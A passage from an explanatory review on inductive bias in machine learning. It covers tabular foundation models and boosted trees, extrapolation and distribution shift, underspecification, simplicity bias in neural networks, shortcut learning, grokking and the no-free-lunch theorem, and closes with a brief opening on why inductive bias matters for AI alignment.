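The number of columns did matter. The researchers replaced each dataset's columns with random mixtures of them, starting with one mixture and adding more. As they added columns, eight conventional classifiers stayed level or improved, but the language model got worse. On most datasets, it did no better than guessing the most common class once there were about 16 columns or more.

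They repeated the test on artificial data with only two underlying features, spread over as many as 64 columns. The extra columns added no information, so the problem was no harder in principle, but the language model's accuracy still fell rapidly.

With two columns, the language model resembled a retrieval method. Its predictions agreed with those of a Gaussian process on 91.6% of test points and with the nearest labelled row on 91.0%. With more columns, none of 252 conventional models agreed with it on more than 64.8% of points. Training on text may have taught the model to compare rows on two numbers but not on many. Tabular foundation models practise comparing rows on many columns, and even a single real table can provide enough practice for useful predictions.

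The contrast suggests that attention and learning from examples are not enough without suitable pretraining tasks. But the comparison is not controlled, because language models also represent numbers differently and do not treat each cell as a unit. The high-dimensional tests used only one model, and newer models may do better. Kong and colleagues instead used a language model, Gemini, to write programs that construct new features for TabFM, and these features improved TabFM's predictions on 41 of TabArena's 51 datasets.

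### What it means to learn an inductive bias

A pretrained network still has an inductive bias, which its developers choose indirectly through the practice tasks, rather than directly, as the designers of a decision tree do by allowing only splits on single columns. The network's architecture and preprocessing also contribute to its bias, as Mitra's use of quantiles shows.

A pretrained network learns in two ways, and their biases can differ. It first learns how to predict, slowly, by gradient descent over millions of tables. It then learns from the labelled rows of one table without changing its weights. Spectral bias may make some prediction methods harder for gradient descent to find, but it does not force the finished network to smooth over every rapid change. For example, TabPFN-2.5 fit rapid oscillations poorly, but Prior Labs added better oscillating functions to the synthetic prior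 and reports that TabPFN-3 fits both slow and rapid ones well. The architecture changed too, so the new prior may not explain all of the improvement.

Mitchell's argument that a learner without a bias cannot generalize also applies when the bias is learned. If a synthetic prior generated every possible yes-or-no function of three binary features equally often, the best prediction for an unseen row would always be 50%, and a network trained on billions of such tables would learn only to predict 50%. Pretraining helps when the practice tasks have regularities that real tables share.

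## How do trees and networks behave outside their training data?

Trees and networks can get the same test score and still make very different predictions for rows unlike any in the training set. Neither family is safer in general, because which one predicts better depends on how the new rows differ from the training rows. A random test split cannot reveal this disagreement, which appears only under distribution shift, when a model trained on one population makes predictions for another.

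### One line, continued in two ways

Suppose the target is y = 2x, and the training table has a row for every 0.01 step from x = 0 to x = 10. A tree with one leaf per row is off by at most 0.01 anywhere in that range, and a small ReLU network can fit the line exactly. On a random test split, the two perform almost equally well.

At x = 20, the tree predicts 20 because the row falls into its last leaf, while a network that keeps its final slope predicts 40. The network is right if the line continues, but the tree is right if y is a fee capped at 20, which levels off at x = 10. In either case, the other model is off by 20. Rows with x below 10 can't distinguish the two cases, so more data from the same range would not help.

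Boosted trees level off in the same way, because every tree in the sum is constant beyond its last threshold. But with several features, they can predict more than the largest training target. Suppose the training target is 0 when two yes-or-no features are both "no", and 10 when exactly one is "yes". After enough rounds, boosted single-split trees predict 20 when both are "yes", because they add the two effects. A random forest cannot exceed the largest training target, because it averages leaf means that all lie within the range of the training targets.

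### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that a ReLU network's predictions approach a straight line along any direction leading away from the origin. If v is the direction, t the distance already covered and h a further step, then as t grows,

f((t + h)·v) − f(t·v) → β·h

The slope β depends on the training data and the direction. The remaining error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error with very small steps.

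Each ReLU unit bends at most once along such a path, so the network must eventually become straight. By the theorem, this happens soon, because few units bend far out. Roughly, if a unit's weight along the path and its offset are independent draws from the same normal distribution, 3% of units bend beyond t = 10 and 0.3% beyond t = 100. Training a very wide network hardly moves these bends.

Xu and colleagues also trained networks of various depths, widths and learning rates. Just outside the training range, a straight line fitted the predictions with an R² above 0.99. (R² is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a fit no better than the mean, and negative for a worse one.) The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots.

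A straight continuation can still have the wrong slope. Under a second theorem, a network trained on enough data recovers a linear target everywhere if the training rows cover every direction from the origin. Values of x from 0 to 10 cover only one of two directions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a prediction of 40 in the example. Centring x and y removes this problem, but a table with many columns rarely covers every direction. For instance, if all the high earners in a table are old, no row combines high income with low age.

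Preprocessing also affects how a network extrapolates. RealMLP squeezes extreme inputs, which brings distant values closer to the training data. If a ReLU network received the squeezed x and kept its final slope, it would predict about 34 at x = 20, and never more than about 44 for any x.

### Tables with exact rules

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, tested extrapolation on tables whose targets follow from a fixed calculation, such as a price after discount and tax. They turned 100 school-level word problems into programs and used each program to generate a table. One test held out random rows, and another held out the 20% of rows with the largest targets. With 102 training rows and 26 test rows, 96% of the targets in the second test were larger than any in training. An answer counted as exact if it rounded to the correct whole number.

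| Method | Exact answers, random rows | Exact answers, largest targets | Median R², largest targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| Random forest | 4.6% | 0.0% | −4.30 |
| RealMLP, simplified | 4.0% | 0.3% | −4.35 |
| TabM | 9.8% | 0.3% | −1.18 |
| TabPFN v2 | 25.3% | 3.8% | −1.34 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| PySR, a search for formulas | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |

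XGBoost and the random forest did worse than if they had always predicted their ceiling, the largest training target, which would have given a median R² of −1.67. The networks trained from scratch did not continue the trend either. TabM's median R² rose to 0.46 with 16 times as many rows, which suggests that a network needs a fair amount of data before it can extrapolate usefully.

This test differs slightly from the situation in the theorem. In 82% of the test rows, every main input was within its training range and only the combination was new, such as a high price together with a high tax rate. The models therefore had to learn how the inputs combine, as well as how to extrapolate a line.

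TabPFN-2.5 followed the trend but rarely found the rule. Increasing the number of rows 16-fold raised its share of exact answers from 39.5% to 62.0% on random rows, but only from 7.8% to 8.2% on the largest targets. PySR's results show that the tables usually contained enough information to find the rule, so the failure comes from inductive bias. But PySR's bias suits this task unusually well because it builds formulas from operations such as addition and multiplication. That bias would be much less useful on noisy tables without a short formula.

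*From Tables to Time* (2025) explains why TabPFN v2 has trouble with trends. Pretraining hides the targets of randomly chosen rows, so the hidden targets usually lie within the range of the known ones. Because the network is rarely trained to predict beyond that range, its forecasts stay within or close to it. The positive R² of TabPFN-2.5 suggests that later changes to the model reduced the problem.

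### Accuracy across subgroups

Some shifts change only the proportions of groups already in the training data. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on a group that makes up 90% of a bank's past applicants, and 75% accurate on everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 88.5%, but it would fall to 82.5% if the two groups became equally large. No change in proportions alone could lower it below 75%, the accuracy on the worst group.

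*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, with more than 340,000 configurations. It divided each dataset into four groups by two attributes, usually race and sex. Several of the methods are designed to perform well on the worst group, for example by giving more weight to the group with the highest loss. Trees are not, yet they matched or beat these methods. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost had significantly higher overall and worst-group accuracy than networks trained for robustness. Another method had the highest worst-group accuracy on only two datasets, and neither difference was significant.

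Tuning the trees also took much less compute. On the largest dataset, searching over 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 training runs of one robust method took 58 GPU days.

The study does not identify why trees did so well. The robust methods all used plain MLPs because their losses require a model that gradient descent can train, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the training objective. Gardner and colleagues think the most likely reason is that trees predict well on tabular data. Overall and worst-group accuracy rose together, with a median correlation of 0.87. Every group appeared in the training rows, so the result does not show how the models would perform on groups they have never seen.

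Pretrained networks have large subgroup gaps as well. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests TabPFN on data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Within a state, accuracy was 79.6% on average but only 66.8% for the worst group. Moving to another state lowered these figures to 78.2% and 64.2%, so the gap between the average and the worst group was far larger than either drop. The newer TabPFN-3.5 had almost the same results. Adapting TabPFN to protect the worst group raised that group's accuracy within states to 71.1% on average, but lowered it from 77.0% to 70.9% in Massachusetts.

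### Does accuracy before a shift predict accuracy after it?

The most accurate models before a shift are often the most accurate afterwards, though how reliably this holds depends on the models compared. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Each task has its own shift, such as a change in region, type of hospital insurance or level of education. They tuned every method on the original population, then scored it on unseen rows from both the original and shifted populations.

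Accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.81, and no method consistently beat boosted trees. But the drop in accuracy varied widely between tasks. The best boosted trees lost 1.3 percentage points when predicting income in a new region, and 34.5 points when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer the next question correctly.

The correlation combines all tasks and methods, so part of it exists because easy tasks tend to stay easy when the data shift. It is weaker evidence that the better of two models on the same task will stay ahead. The benchmark also includes only tasks on which tuned standard models lost accuracy, so it does not measure how often a shift leaves accuracy unharmed.

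Accuracy tended to fall more where the share of positive cases changed more (correlation about 0.7). Such a change can lower overall accuracy even if the model is as accurate as before on each class. If a model recognizes 90% of the people who repay a loan and 60% of those who default, its accuracy is 84% when a fifth of borrowers default, but 75% when half do.

Methods designed for robustness reduced the gap between models' scores before and after a distribution shift, but mainly by lowering the score before it. A model that scores 80% before a shift and 75% after it has a smaller gap than one that scores 85% and 75%, but it performs no better after the shift.

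### Pretrained networks under shift and drift

Pretrained networks also lose accuracy under distribution shift. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*. ROC AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the shift, and models that did better before the shift tended to do better after it. The study did not include trees, so it cannot show which family lost less. Its comparison of pretraining on real and artificial tables is unreliable because it counts TabFM as pretrained on real data but describes that pretraining as artificial.

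One likely cause is that each practice table in standard pretraining comes from a single process, so the network never encounters a shift during that training. Even so, *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) reports that the ordinary model sometimes beats specialized methods when the features change but their relation to the target does not. In *Beyond IID*, however, tuned trees and networks did better on groups absent from the training rows.

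*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the synthetic tables used for pretraining. It generates them from causal graphs whose connections change over time, and a second random graph determines how they change. A network pretrained on such tables can learn to project changes into the future. In one artificial example, the network saw two drifting classes at four points in time and had to separate them at the next three. It moved the boundary along with the classes, and its predictions became less certain over time, while ordinary TabPFN mostly kept the old boundary.

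The benefit was much smaller on real data. The table shows the ROC AUC on rows from later periods.

| Model | 8 artificial datasets | 10 real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| Ordinary TabPFN | 0.749 | 0.820 |
| CatBoost | 0.730 | 0.796 |

The artificial datasets had larger shifts, and their changes may also have been easier to extrapolate. On the real datasets, the new version improved accuracy from 71.2% to 73.6% and gave more reliable probabilities. But *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) found no overall benefit on 14 other datasets, where the new version's accuracy after a shift was 1.4 points lower on average. Some of those datasets came from images, and many of the shifts did not involve time, so the model was not designed for them.

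Drift is easier to handle when new labels keep arriving. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nine data streams, five of them real. Each model predicted a row's label before receiving it. The pretrained networks kept the most recent labelled rows as context. TabFM had the highest accuracy on eight of the nine streams and averaged 86.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best method designed for streams. Drift-Resilient TabPFN averaged 83.8% and the original TabPFN 80.5%. The two TabPFN models have the same size and architecture, so the difference between them comes from pretraining.

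On some streams, accuracy depended on fresh context. On data from smart meters, TabICLv2 was 90.6% accurate when its context changed after every row, but 71.0% when it changed after every 1,000 rows. TabFM was also slow, taking about 167 milliseconds per row on a GPU, while a strong tree ensemble took about 8 on a CPU. The tree methods in this comparison update row by row, so the study doesn't show how well regularly retrained boosted trees would do.

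### Equal test scores, different models

Even models of the same kind, trained by the same procedure, can perform similarly on the test set but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models with nearly the same test score. The test data then give no reason to prefer one of these models, so which one the user gets depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the random starting weights.

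The simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. The early case numbers fit both pairs of values equally well, but in the standard equations the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with 4.5%.

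When a table's columns are strongly correlated, models that do equally well on familiar data can also differ much more on new data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so the researchers grouped them into clusters and gave each model a different set of variants, one from each cluster. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their errors varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so choosing the model that did best on the British data hardly helped in finding one that did well on the other group.

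Neural networks that differed only in their random seed showed the same pattern. Fifty image classifiers scored close to 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, their average score fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

The drop in average performance and the wider spread between models are different problems. If ten models all drop from 90% to 80%, they probably learned a pattern that fits the training data but does not hold in the new population, and retraining with another seed won't help. If they drop to anything between 70% and 89%, some of them learned a pattern that still works, but the training procedure gives no way to tell which ones. A test that imitates the new conditions could identify them, but a larger random test set could not.

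This is consistent with TableShift's correlation of 0.81, because that benchmark compares tasks and methods with widely different scores, while D'Amour and colleagues compare models that are almost tied. A large lead before a shift may therefore help predict which model does better afterwards, but a lead of a few tenths of a point is of very little use.

Disagreement between models can also warn of harmful shifts before any new labels arrive. Nguyen and colleagues briefly retrain the last part of a pretrained network to change its predictions on the new rows while keeping those on a set of old rows correct. This is hard to do when the new rows resemble the old ones, so the error on the old rows stays high. If the new rows are different, retraining can achieve both, and the low error triggers an alarm. Across the 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts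 and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. However, the theorem behind it covers only extreme shifts, and its main condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it.

### Is either family safer?

Trees are safer in the limited sense that their predictions stay moderate far from the data. If someone enters x = 1,000 by mistake in the first example, the tree still predicts 20, while the network predicts 2,000. In classification, a network's score can keep rising in a straight line until the predicted probability is close to 100%. Suppose the probability is 88% at the edge of the data, which is a score of 2, and the score rises by 0.5 per unit. Ten units further on, the score is 7 and the probability is 99.9%. A tree would still predict 88%, although it has no better evidence for that figure than the network has for 99.9%.

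A moderate prediction is still wrong if the trend continues. Most shifts in real tables involve familiar values in new proportions or combinations. For these shifts, the evidence favours trees over older networks on subgroups, but not consistently elsewhere. Helli and colleagues cite Wild-Tab, a benchmark of three large regression datasets, where boosted trees had no advantage over MLPs. Pretrained networks have the best results so far when new labels keep arriving, while tuned conventional models, whether trees or networks, are the better choice for unseen groups. The safer choice therefore depends on the shift, and results on a test split that imitates the expected shift are a better guide than the type of model.

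## Where does a network's preference for simple functions come from?

A network's preference for simple functions comes partly from its architecture and partly from gradient descent, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes. A large network can represent many functions that fit the same training rows, yet training usually finds a fairly simple one. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It differs from spectral bias, which concerns the order in which a network learns the parts of a function.

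The source of the bias affects how easily developers can change it. If gradient descent alone produced the bias, every network trained that way would share it. But developers may be able to give a network one that suits the data better if the bias comes from components they can replace.

### The case for gradient descent

The clearest evidence that training matters comes from changing only the optimizer. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a small ReLU network that classifies points in a plane. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary is bent, but a straight vertical line does nearly as well.

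Plain gradient descent provably turns every unit towards the horizontal direction, so the network learns a straight boundary. A simplified version of Adam uses only the sign of each derivative, so it takes steps as large for weak features as for strong ones. With this method, the network learns a bent boundary, which has a lower error under certain conditions. The proofs assume unlimited data and a simplified loss. In experiments on six datasets with misleading features, networks trained with Adam also did better than those trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches of rows.

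These results show that the optimizer affects how simple the learned function is, but not that a network would learn complicated functions without gradient descent.

### Random weights already favour simple functions

Consider a single unit with two inputs, each 1 or −1, that answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. There are 16 yes-or-no functions of two such inputs. If w₁, w₂ and b are random numbers between −1 and 1, the functions have these probabilities:

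| Functions | Number of them | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, or copying or reversing one input | 6 | 8.3% |
| "And" or "or", with either input possibly reversed | 8 | 6.25% |
| XOR and its opposite | 2 | 0% |

Nothing has been trained here. The simplest functions are more common because more combinations of weights produce them.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found a far stronger bias in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. Seven inputs allow 128 different rows and therefore 2¹²⁸ functions. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. All the common ones had short descriptions, judged by how far a compression algorithm could shrink the list of 128 outputs. The results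 fit a bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) is the length of the description and a and b are constants. By extrapolation, they estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* why such a bias helps with new rows. Suppose a learner draws random weights until the network fits all n training rows. If each draw produces the target function with probability p, the learner needs about 1/p draws to find it. A function that is wrong on at least 10% of rows fits n random ones with probability at most 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of accepting such a function before finding the target is at most about 0.9ⁿ/p. For a simple target with p = 1/1,000, 100 rows keep this chance below 3%. A complicated target with p = 10⁻³⁰ requires 690 rows for the same limit.

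Real training does not draw weights at random, so the argument applies only if gradient descent finds much the same functions as random sampling. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) by training networks a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They treated networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, for which there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. They then drew a million samples from an approximation to the distribution of random networks that fit the training data. The two methods had 913 functions in common, and 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random ones computed one of these. The average error was 1.9% after training and 1.6% with random sampling.

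Another test used a small table of ionosphere data, with 301 training rows and 34 features. Agreement was fairly good, with average errors of 4.6% for Adam and 5.4% for random sampling. However, the approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

Simplicity and good predictions could be correlated for some other reason, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of the simplicity bias in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They used networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, because larger random weights weaken the bias in these networks. After training on 64 of the 128 possible rows, the weakly biased network did much worse than the strongly biased one on simple targets, and both did badly on very complicated ones.

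Even the weak bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complicated functions still dominated because the number of functions doubles with every extra bit of description. To prevent this, a bias has to halve each function's probability with every extra bit.

### Would random search do as well?

With very few training examples, gradient descent finds networks that classify new images more accurately than those found by random search. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, fitted 2,000 networks to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Random networks that happened to fit all 16 images classified 82.8% of new ones correctly, compared with 96.3% for networks trained with SGD.

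An earlier study found almost no difference, but it started training from unusually large weights. With such weights, the loss is already low once every training image is classified correctly, so training nearly stops there. When Peleg and Hein started SGD the same way, it reached only 83.6%.

They also varied the size of the network. Extra width improved the trained networks but hardly affected the random ones, so that benefit comes from SGD. Extra depth hurt both about equally, which suggests that the harm comes from the architecture.

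The amount of data may explain why these results differ from Mingard's, which used 10,000 training images. Random search is impractical at that scale, since a function that guesses at random has only about one chance in four billion of fitting even 32 yes-or-no labels. Pakman and colleagues instead used a method from physics that walks randomly through the possible weights and increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. How strongly it must avoid a combination shows how many weight settings produce it.

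They applied this to three architectures with 30, 300 and 600 training images. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the data grew. This could reconcile the earlier studies, although the networks' weights were restricted to 1 and −1, and 600 images is still a small training set.

The shape of the network matters too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, in a simple setting, that most weights that fit the data generalize well when a network is deep relative to its width. When it is wide relative to its depth, most of them do not, and gradient descent is necessary for good generalization. Architecture and training therefore probably contribute different amounts in different networks.

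### Which components produce the bias?

If networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, something in the architecture must cause this. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause by giving random weights to many kinds of network and measuring the complexity of the resulting functions. They measured the share of high-frequency waves in each function, the share of high-order polynomials, and how well the function could be compressed.

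Networks with ReLU units produced simple functions at every depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, the functions became much more complicated as depth or weights increased. This is partly because doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output without changing its shape, whereas doubling the input of tanh makes its rise steeper. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values, also kept functions simple. Multiplying internal values by one another made the functions more complicated. The network's width made no difference.

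The bias carries over to trained networks. In one test, the inputs were whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label alternate more often. A ReLU network could fit the training rows in all three versions but predicted new rows well only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activations solved every version once the activation was suitably scaled. Others failed at every scale, so the right level of complexity is not enough to predict new rows well.

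The starting weights do not explain why the trained function is simple. When Teney and colleagues started a simplicity-biased network from weights that represented a complicated function, training still did not produce a complicated one. They also built a network with no preference between slow and rapid waves. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise, and after training it was practically useless.

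This account fits the idea that simple functions fill most of the weight space, with the addition that the network's components determine which functions do so. Most of the experiments used small networks, and Teney and colleagues do not rule out a further bias from gradient descent.

### Learning an activation function for each dataset

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and three co-authors asked which activation functions suit different kinds of data. They learned the function's shape from the data instead of testing a list of candidates. They described the function by its height at about 50 points, usually between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines, which allows smooth curves, waves and sudden jumps.

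The method uses two loops. The inner loop trains an MLP from new random weights with a fixed activation function. The outer loop measures the MLP's loss on validation data and adjusts the activation function to reduce that loss. Each round also uses a new split between training and validation data, so the activation function can't depend on one favorable set of initial weights or one split. Afterwards, the researchers fix the function and train a new network with it in the usual way.

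To measure complexity, they draw a line between two training rows with different labels and record the network's predictions along it. They subtract the straight line between the first and last prediction, then add up the sizes of all changes in what remains:

TV = average over lines of Σₖ |gₖ₊₁ − gₖ|

Here gₖ is the remaining value at point k. The measure, total variation, is normally averaged over 200 lines of 100 points each, but these values are for single lines of five points.

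| Predictions | Shape | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | straight line | 0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 9, 10 | smooth curve | 6 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | jump | 15 |
| 0, 10, 0, 10, 10 | oscillation | 30 |

Without the subtraction, the first three would all score 10, because each rises from 0 to 10 without turning back.

### Tables and images need different biases

On 16 classification tables from the benchmark of Grinsztajn and colleagues, MLPs with ReLU units generally did worse than boosted trees. Learned activation functions closed the gap, and so did tanh with a single tuned scaling factor. The best networks applied a separate learned function to each feature before the first layer, and they sometimes beat the trees. On the electricity dataset, their predictions changed sharply along the original axes, much like a tree's.

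Activation functions inside the network act on mixtures of columns, so learning them does not create a preference for the original axes. The success of learned activation functions therefore supports the irregularity explanation more directly than the success of numerical embeddings does. But the level of complexity that gave the best accuracy varied between tables, and ReLU networks did well on some of them with fairly simple functions.

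The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers rescaled every column to the range −1 to 1, which leaves extreme values in place. A learned function for each feature can compress those values, so part of its benefit may come from better preprocessing. The trees also came from Matlab's standard boosting program, so the study doesn't show that these networks would match a carefully tuned XGBoost.

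On four standard image classification datasets, by contrast, learned activation functions improved accuracy only slightly or not at all. When the search started from a ReLU, it found a function very close to GELU, a smooth version of ReLU already in wide use. When it started from zero, it found wave-like functions that worked equally well. ReLU is therefore a good choice for these images, but not the only one. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also distinguishes between types of image task instead of treating simplicity as helpful for all of them.

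The network needed a different bias for the same images when it had to predict the class number as a quantity, with 3 between 2 and 4. The table shows accuracy after rounding each prediction to the nearest class.

| Activation function | Digits (MNIST) | Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7% | 73.9% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| Learned on the same dataset | 79.7% | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.6% |

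More complex functions were more accurate here, which was not true when the network treated the numbers as separate classes. But the task is somewhat artificial. The numbering of clothes or photographs is arbitrary, so the target has to jump between similar images, which ordinary regression targets don't have to do.

### Shortcut learning

Simplicity bias can also make a network rely on the wrong feature. In shortcut learning, a model uses an easy feature that predicts the target in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a network may classify birds by the water behind them.

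*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* reports an experiment on images that each combine a handwritten digit and a photograph. In training, both parts indicated which of ten classes was correct. In each of two test sets, only one part did. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance.

The researchers then learned one activation function for each part, using validation images in which only that part was informative. Networks with these functions shifted towards the digit or the photograph, even though the training images had not changed. To use this method, researchers must know in advance which feature is the right one, because they supply that information through the validation images.

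The shift was also incomplete, as accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone. With enough further training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the simple feature, so the benefit depended on stopping early. The researchers conclude that shortcut learning is not an inevitable effect of SGD. Vasudeva and colleagues reduced shortcut learning on similar images by changing only the optimizer, so architecture and training can both affect it.

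The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule's total cost is

L + N·D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training rows and D is the number of extra bits per row caused by its imperfect predictions. With invented costs for the bird example, the totals are as follows.

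| Rule based on | L | D | 1,000 rows | 10,000 rows | 100,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 50 | 0.20 | 250 | 2,050 | 20,050 |
| Bird | 450 | 0.05 | 500 | 950 | 5,450 |
| Bird and details of each location | 2,450 | 0 | 2,450 | 2,450 | 2,450 |

The theory predicts that a network will use the background with 1,000 rows and the bird with 10,000. With 100,000, it predicts that the network will learn details of each location, which may be useless in a new place. Adding data can therefore first remove a shortcut and later encourage a more complicated one. In experiments with coloured, watermarked digits, networks changed the features they used in the predicted order.

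### Grokking

A network sometimes fits its training data quickly but predicts new cases correctly only after much longer training. This delayed improvement, known as grokking, typically appears on small arithmetic tasks such as addition modulo 27, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by 27. There are 27² = 729 possible questions, and the network trains on 80% of them.

A network with one hidden layer reached high test accuracy about ten times faster with a learned activation function than with ReLU, and the grokking delay almost disappeared. The learned function resembled a sine wave, which suits the task because remainders repeat at regular intervals. A ReLU network has to build that repetition from straight pieces. The result supports the view that grokking arises from a mismatch between the task and the network's inductive bias.

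The tenfold figure doesn't include the work of learning the activation function, which requires training many networks on the same task. But that work can be shared across tasks. A single function learned on 22 arithmetic tasks together gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Some networks with learned functions later lost test accuracy, while ReLU networks that had grokked a task did not.

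### Simple by what measure?

The arithmetic tasks show that a function can be simple to state and still be hard for a particular network to learn. Simplicity depends on the building blocks available. Suppose a table has 100 features with 1,000 possible thresholds each. A tree needs about 17 bits to specify a split on one feature, since log₂(100 · 1,000) is 16.6. A rotation-invariant network needs no fewer bits to describe that boundary than to describe one that mixes all the features. It needs a weight for every feature, or about 1,000 bits at 10 bits per weight. The tree is at a disadvantage when the boundary is diagonal, such as age = income with both rescaled.

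Total variation is also only one measure of complexity. It gives a high score to a sharp threshold, even though that is the simplest function a tree can learn. The finding that some tables need complex functions therefore applies only to this measure, and the success of trees on those tables doesn't show that tables reward complexity in general. Trees may have their own simplicity bias, towards functions with few splits. Marty and colleagues' theory allows for this, because the length of a description in it depends on the learner.

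Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, is a universal measure only in the sense that changing the programming language alters it by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference hardly matters for enormous datasets, but for small ones it can affect which function counts as simpler. Listing 300 yes-or-no targets takes only 300 bits, far less than the gap between 17 and 1,000 in the example.

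The reasoning can also become circular, since one could call any function a learner prefers "simple" for that learner. A preference for simplicity explains something only if the measure of simplicity is fixed before the results are known. Valle Pérez and colleagues met this condition by measuring random networks first, then checking which targets trained networks could learn.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

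If each learner has its own notion of simplicity, no single notion can be best for every possible dataset. Wolpert proved a version of this in 1996. Averaged over all possible ways to assign yes-or-no targets, every learner, including boosted trees, is right on exactly 50% of unseen rows. Mitchell's unbiased learner could not generalize for the same reason.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply that this average has little to do with real data. Almost all possible sets of targets are random noise. By a standard counting bound, fewer than one in 500,000 can be compressed by even 20 bits. Real targets are far more regular. For most of the tables they tried, the researchers used MLPs to compress the targets to well below their original size.

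Goldblum and colleagues argue that networks share this preference for regularity even outside the field they were designed for. They arranged the columns of tables as pixels and trained small image networks on the resulting images. The networks predicted well even though the arrangement had no spatial meaning. A mathematical bound based only on how far the networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy. Language models with random weights also produced simple sequences more often than complicated ones.

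They conclude that one flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can handle many kinds of data. One can also use validation data to choose between several learners. With 20,000 validation rows, one could compare 100 million models and, with 99% probability, overestimate the winner's accuracy by less than 3.4 percentage points. With 200 rows, that bound rises to 34 points. On small tables, the bias a learner starts with still matters a great deal.

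The reply refutes the claim that every problem needs its own specially designed learner, but it does not show that all preferences for simplicity are equally good. The image networks did much better than chance, but the experiment did not test whether they could match boosted trees. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* accepts that the usual bias of networks works well on average and disputes only that it is best for every task. Tabular foundation models support both positions, because a single network works on very different tables but gets much of its bias from pretraining.

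## What does this say about AI alignment?

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Inductive bias matters here because training data are usually consistent with many goals, just as Mitchell's five training rows were consistent with eight functions. If several policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) earn full reward in training, the learner's bias determines which one it learns, and those policies may lead to very different behavior outside training.

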